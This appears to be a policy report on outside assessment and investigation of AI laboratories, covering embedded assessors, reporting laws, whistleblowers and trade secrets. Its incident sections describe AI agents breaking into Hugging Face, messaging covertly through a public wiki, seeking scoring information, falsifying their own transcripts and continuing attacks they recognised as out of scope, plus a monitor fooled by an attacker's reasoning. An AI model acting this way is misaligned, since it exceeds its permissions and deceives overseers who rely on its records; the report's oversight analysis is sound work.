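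Access to the model's internals helped most in catching a developer that cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input. The early layers were the most useful, presumably because they show most clearly which input the model actually received.

The lie-detection task tested whether probes could distinguish lies from honest replies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, and access to more layers added little. For kinds of lies absent from the training data, deeper access did not always help, but bigger probes did.

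Negotiators can use these results to trade one kind of access for another. If the audit concerns a model's average behaviour, a developer that won't open up the model's internals could offer many more queries instead. That offer would help little if the auditor suspects the developer of cheating. However, most of the audited models were tiny, the researchers already knew the right answers, and a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also left out documents, logs and interviews, which are much of what an assessor gains from working inside the company.

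### What a developer and its guests must settle

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an embedded assessor must answer before work starts. Their paper focuses on the risks of internal use.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of AI agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models pursue the aims their developers intend | All three, at a minimum |
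| How do they gather information? | Live systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they look? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
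| What terms apply? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Settle all four in advance, and leave editorial control with the assessor |
| What becomes public? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, and a published response from the developer |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; the government | The senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

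They prefer a continuous presence because a developer's safeguards change too fast for periodic visits, and staff can tidy up before a visit they expect. Unannounced checks are standard in food, drug and nuclear inspection, but an AI company would have to arrange vetting, devices and supervision at short notice, and might refuse. An assessor who is there every day gets much of the benefit of unannounced checks.

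They would reverse the usual burden of justifying access to information. The assessor would get any relevant material she asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, and the developer would have to tell her that reason.

They also consider an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the assessor could disclose that the review had taken place. It might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would be most useful to the companies with the worst results. They instead recommend limiting the developer to narrow redactions and having the assessor state whether any redaction affects her conclusions.

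Reporting to government is the weakest part of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues want unresolved dangers to be reported to an authority eventually, but they leave this out of their starting point because it may be hard to establish while participation is voluntary for developers. For now, they want the contract to preserve each assessor's legal right to blow the whistle.

### Promises in September, bargaining in October

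Developers used to have much more control over publication. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report went into a system card. Evaluators also needed its approval to publish results from pre-release tests.

The terms were still tight when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

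Companies made more generous promises that September, after the break-ins. Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later, Reuters reported. Altman pledged "employee-like access". In an open letter, evaluators demanded control of their own findings, broad access to laboratories and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Under the minimum conditions of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, assessors must also avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result.

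Late that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document whose four safety measures include independent evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the companies that agreed to independent evaluations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how to carry out the evaluations, so a company that signed it could still bargain over every important term.

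Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information that outsiders need to judge a model's risks. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

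Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over full reports, but that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies contradict the report less than they seem to, because a company that decides what counts as confidential can remove a great deal without vetoing publication.

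By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of the sources.

### METR's desk at Anthropic

A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Otherwise, employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it can check the company's conduct as well as its models. Amodei had promised "ongoing access", which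 implies a standing presence instead of a visit.

Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers will know where material was removed, which the summer pilot at OpenAI did not guarantee.

Within three weeks of the announcement, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automating AI research.

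METR is the only assessor on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Assessors on the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

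### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) allows assessors to publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table draws on terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Scope | Length | Publication |
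|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Set by the task; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope | Independent, subject to redaction |
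| Transluce, an AI research group | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Set by the task | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

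Press accounts of these deals, and of METR's at Anthropic, give no payment figures. METR has other funding, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Thezvi thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

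Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that the models do not try to do so in tough tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

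Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are more restricted. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

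At Larkspur, the engineer who knew about the online machine might not be on the approved list, and she would probably keep quiet if the assessor had to tell her employer before speaking with her.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

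The critics are right about the promise, but the programme still gives outsiders access to training data and unreleased models that few have ever seen. Its larger gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All four are closer to evaluations than to audits, and even excellent reports could leave that question unanswered. OpenAI nevertheless presents the assignments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

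### What the company still controls

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those banks do not choose their examiners and cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, agree the scope of the work with them and can decline to renew the arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

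There is already some evidence that concern about future invitations affects what assessors write, even when the company makes no threats. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

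A developer that decides when to hold a review can wait until it expects a good result, as Charnock and colleagues note. It can also skip the review if it expects to fail, so the public learns most about the companies most willing to be examined.

An invited assessor also cannot make anyone fix a problem. If she found that Larkspur's test machines were online again, she could tell the head of safety and perhaps the board, and describe the lapse in her next report. She could not order Larkspur to take them offline, and Larkspur could let her contract run out.

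## How is a suspected violation at an AI laboratory investigated?

When something goes wrong at an AI laboratory, the developer usually investigates itself. It decides whether an incident deserves an inquiry, which records to keep, whether to let outsiders in and what to fix. In August 2026, three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them unusually good access but set the limits of the inquiry and could redact their report.

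### Accident, broken promise or broken law

The penalty for an incident depends on what kind of wrong it was. Larkspur's test machine was accidentally online for six hours in May. A state can't normally punish an accident unless a law required the company to prevent it.

Larkspur had also promised in its safety policy to keep such machines offline. Breaking a promise like this usually harms only a company's reputation. But if Larkspur is large enough to fall under California's SB 53 and made the promise in its published framework, it has also broken the law, and the state could seek a fine.

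### How violations come to light

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that AI agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took that system offline, and security tests resumed two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

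OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

Sometimes outsiders find the evidence first. In late August, researchers Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd discovered that AI agents had swapped messages by making more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers. They linked the activity to OpenAI through usernames and public server logs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), but the company did not discuss the incident publicly until Reuters had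 reported it. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already described, and that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Von Arx and Slade Byrd could find this case because the agents had written on a public website, but the warnings of 27 June and 5 July existed only inside OpenAI, so they could not have found those.

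### Reporting deadlines

Laws that require developers to report incidents are meant to reduce this dependence on luck.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
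| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending in Congress | 72 hours |

These deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident or, under the FRONTIER Act, reasonably believes that one has happened. One of Anthropic's models attacked an outside organisation in January 2026, and the company did not find out until August. Even with a 24-hour deadline, the report would have come about seven months after the attack. Requiring developers to monitor their tests and keep the logs would therefore do more to expose such cases than shortening the deadlines.

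A deadline is also of little use if the law defines an incident too narrowly, as California's probably does. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Officials could then hear about a dangerous model before it did any damage.

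According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the federal discussion draft released in June would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that failed to comply.

### Whistleblowers

If Larkspur discovers the May lapse and decides to keep quiet, the public might learn of it only from an employee who risks her job by disclosing it.

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that ordinary whistleblower laws would have done little for employees like him. These laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried those employees were not yet illegal.

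Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes.

California's SB 53 addresses both problems, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. SB 53 would probably protect Larkspur's test engineer, but an accountant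 who overheard her would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers only suspected violations of law.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports online. But the directive only protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it has the same gap that Sayidali and colleagues describe. It also offers little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

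Congress has not passed any whistleblower protection specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would cover contractors and protect people who report either illegal conduct or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act has no such protection, is a co-sponsor.

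### Preserving the evidence

Once a developer knows about an incident, it has to stop the damage without destroying the evidence. On 5 July OpenAI saved the storage of the system it took offline. After it discovered the link to Hugging Face, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and wiped and reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised. These were sensible ways to contain the incident, but wiping a machine erases any evidence on it that nobody has copied.

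American law forbids companies from destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation and requires them to keep relevant evidence when they expect a lawsuit. But no American AI law specifically requires a developer to secure its logs as soon as a model misbehaves, so in practice the developer decides whether to do so.

AI agents suspected of a violation may also be able to alter the evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, after agents had gained powers that might have let them edit it. The outside investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered much, but could not rule it out. They also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts (records of what each agent did and reasoned), though all the examples they found were small tests.

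OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its lawyers. Companies often commission investigations through lawyers because this can help keep the results out of court, but it does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a data breach report it had commissioned through its lawyers.

### Seven questions for METR and Redwood

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry, separate from the review of its monitoring systems already under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

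The inquiry had seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the security test had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents' use of message boards during training in May and their continued attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July fell outside the dates under investigation.

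The inquiry covered only the models, not the company. An oversight body would have wanted to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June and who decided to resume testing on 7 July. Any evidence that OpenAI broke a rule or a promise may well be found in those decisions.

### Two days become six

METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Its investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200. Late on the last day, they also received a full copy of the message board. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

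OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and this time they checked how complete the transcripts were. They took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and could match only three of them to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI had compiled the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and that search had missed most of the relevant agents.

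For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these, and the new ones brought their total to about 1,300. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to the agents that had probably written them.

The extra access led to two findings that the investigators would have missed if the inquiry had ended after two days. On the third visit, they learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They also discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others, which corrected their understanding of how the agents organised themselves.

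OpenAI deserves credit for granting each extension, because it could have refused. But the investigators depended on its voluntary cooperation throughout. They could not search its systems and had to ask for each set of data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who were under no legal duty to answer. They also could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

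### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, because it had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR did find ordinary mistakes. One of the agents doing the analysis left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable.

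Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own monitoring. It reports that when it tested a new AI monitor on its past incidents, the monitor missed the worst one because it accepted the attacking model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. The next investigators will probably have to use AI too, since this inquiry would have been impossible without it in the time available. They would do better to use a model that was not involved, and to have people check a random sample of its work against the original records.

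### The findings and OpenAI's reply

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and most sought information about how the test was scored. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. An automated search of all the transcripts found between three and six genuine cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but none of those agents did so.

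OpenAI saw drafts of METR's report before publication and returned feedback or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. It could remove any non-public information except a broad description of the report's scope and terms. Regulators such as the European Commission also let an accused company respond before they decide, but the Commission writes the decision itself. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some of the background on how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

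The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but they admit they worried about discouraging future invitations. This worry affected their judgment calls, and readers cannot tell which passages they softened.

METR published its report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI released its own. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

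### Anthropic investigates itself

Anthropic's investigation of break-ins by its own models shows what a developer can do with full access, and why it shouldn't be the only judge. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts and halted its security tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. In its first public account, on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures than to failures of its models' values. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told they had no internet access.

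In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its targets were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but generally kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

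METR could not run experiments like these on OpenAI's main model. Anthropic's access to its own systems helped it correct a mistake, but its first explanation had also been the more comfortable one for the company.

Preparing for outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find a fourth incident. While gathering material for METR in August, it noticed transcripts that its first search had missed, and these led it to the incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

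METR's inquiry at Anthropic has wider terms than its inquiry at OpenAI. METR has eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can speak with employees who have permission to share confidential information. Both sides must agree to an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. No results appear to have come out by early December.

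### What an air accident board can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not need an invitation to investigate an air accident. An airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes over. The board's investigators set the scope of the investigation and can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena documents and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers can take part because they know the aircraft, and they can propose findings, but the board writes the report.

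The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies and their staff have less reason to withhold information. Anthropic says it followed a similar "blameless" approach, in which engineers look for faults in a system rather than for someone to punish. This approach works well in aviation partly because separate authorities examine whether anyone broke the law. The Federal Aviation Administration can fine an airline over an accident the board is investigating, and prosecutors can bring charges.

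In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and refitted it without its bolts. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, complained to a Senate committee that Boeing had not named the employees on the team responsible, and the company soon supplied a list. That June, after Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the inquiry, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information. At AI laboratories, by contrast, the investigators fear losing access.

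Even with legal powers, the board could not obtain a record of the panel's removal, because Boeing had none, or the security video, which Boeing had recorded over. The board took until June 2025 to publish its conclusion that Boeing had failed to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. METR finished in four weeks, and speed matters more when a developer may replace a model within months. An AI accident board could publish early findings and continue its work, but it would also need developers to keep logs and report close calls. Outsiders could not see the warnings at OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide.

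### Referral and remedy

OpenAI chose its own remedies. It disabled the security test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It also promised stronger containment and closer monitoring. Under its terms, METR could not judge whether these measures were adequate, and it had no power to order other measures.

An outside investigator who found a violation could report it to an authority such as California's Attorney General or the European Commission, which reportedly plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. But few authorities would have to act on her report, or on one from a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Violations that inspectors have documented may continue until prosecutors step in, as happened in the Envigo case.

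Criminal charges over the break-ins seem less likely. American prosecutors can decline to investigate a victim's criminal complaint. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, says in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files one, which may be true in some countries. The main US federal hacking law also generally requires intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic meant the models to attack outsiders.

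Congress may get answers sooner. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, so they could ask OpenAI who decided to resume testing on 7 July, but they cannot fine a company for what they learn.

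## Can trade secrets be protected without disabling the inspector?

A developer can tell an inspector a trade secret without losing legal protection for it, as long as the inspector has to keep it confidential. That protection ends permanently once the secret becomes public. Most legal objections to disclosure concern publication, so they are much weaker against an inspector who reports privately to a regulator. But everyone else then has to trust the inspector's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

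### Why almost any fact about training can qualify

Under US federal law and similar state laws, information can be a trade secret if a company guards it and it is valuable because competitors lack it. It need not be clever or technical. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work as examples. If Larkspur spends six months on a training method that fails, a rival that hears about the failure saves six months, so knowledge of the failure can be a trade secret.

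AI developers rely on secrecy more than most companies because other kinds of intellectual property protect them poorly. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces model weights. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application, but much AI progress comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. A developer that publishes its training recipe usually loses its legal protection, whereas a drug company can publish a molecule's structure and keep its patent.

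Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that specific instructions are easier to protect than general facts because a competitor can copy them directly. But courts usually rule on a claim of secrecy only when someone contests it. Until then, a company can black out anything that arguably qualifies as a trade secret, including facts that are merely embarrassing.

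### Telling a regulator in confidence

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An inspector who told a rival about Larkspur's training method would lose her job and could go to prison for up to a year. The Act mainly covers federal officers and employees, so it would not ordinarily apply to staff at METR or a licensed private verifier. Contracts and general trade secret law would bind them, but a system built on private inspectors should probably have a criminal penalty of its own.

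The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop took in food stamps. Agencies no longer have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. They can withhold information that a business customarily keeps private, at least where the government has promised confidentiality. A company that learns of a planned release can sue to stop it.

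These rules give a developer good protection against a journalist's request for an inspection file, but they do not let an agency withhold the file from Congress.

### When publication becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use them when considering competitors' products.

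The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed secrecy, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 companies knew that the agency might disclose their data, so Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted from then on. Even for the protected data, Monsanto could seek only compensation, and the Court left the law in place.

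In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might reduce risks to public health. Musser calls it the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought publication would destroy the secret's entire value, which is automatically a taking. The other applied the usual balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action.

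A more recent case favours disclosure. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about their costs, revenue and prices, and can publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. According to inversecondemnation, a property law blog, Oregon had never published a trade secret under the law. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the industry's claim that the law was, on its face, a taking of private property. Judge Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed on this one because Oregon's public-interest exception was so old that no company could reasonably expect absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026), the trade association that brought the case, then petitioned the Supreme Court.

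In all three cases, the companies worried about what officials might do with the information after receiving it. An AI inspectorate should therefore be careful about what it promises. An absolute guarantee of secrecy would make developers more willing to open their files, but the government might have to pay compensation if it later needed to publish a warning. Hattingh fears that current AI transparency laws encourage developers to expect too much secrecy by letting them redact any trade secret. Musser suggests that the government require disclosure in exchange for a benefit such as a licence, make no promise of secrecy, and let an arbitrator value any secret it reveals. Some scholars reply that the government cannot make a company surrender its property rights in exchange for a licence.

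### xAI's challenge in California

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such exception. AB 2013 also covers models released as early as January 2022, before anybody could have known about the duty.

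xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025. It claims that its choice and use of datasets are trade secrets, and that the law takes them without payment, either outright or by destroying much of their value. It also argues that AB 2013 is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In passages quoted by the National Law Review, xAI complains that competitors would get "a roadmap" to its methods, while consumers care far more about how well a product works.

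On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land reports that the judge found xAI had the right to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but considered its takings claim too abstract. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the court accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI appealed, and S.T.O.P. (2026), an anti-surveillance group, joined a brief arguing that xAI had complied without apparent harm to its business.

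The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

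If xAI won its takings claim, a state could still inspect datasets in private, because the secrets would remain secret. A win might even encourage legislators to choose confidential inspection over publication, and Hattingh suggests that such inspection could satisfy some of the public interest. The First Amendment claim threatens more laws. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would call into question the disclosure duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But a defeat for xAI would be weak evidence that courts would uphold laws requiring more detail, because AB 2013 requires so little.

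The March ruling also suggests a sensible rule for inspections. A developer that wants to withhold something from an inspector, or keep it out of her report, should have to identify the secret and explain how disclosing it would harm the company.

### The European rules

EU Directive 2016/943 defines trade secrets in much the same way as American law, but it expressly preserves laws that require companies to reveal them to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A developer therefore cannot use the directive to refuse a lawful request from the AI Office. The directive also protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest. The American law on animal research committees has no exception for such disclosures.

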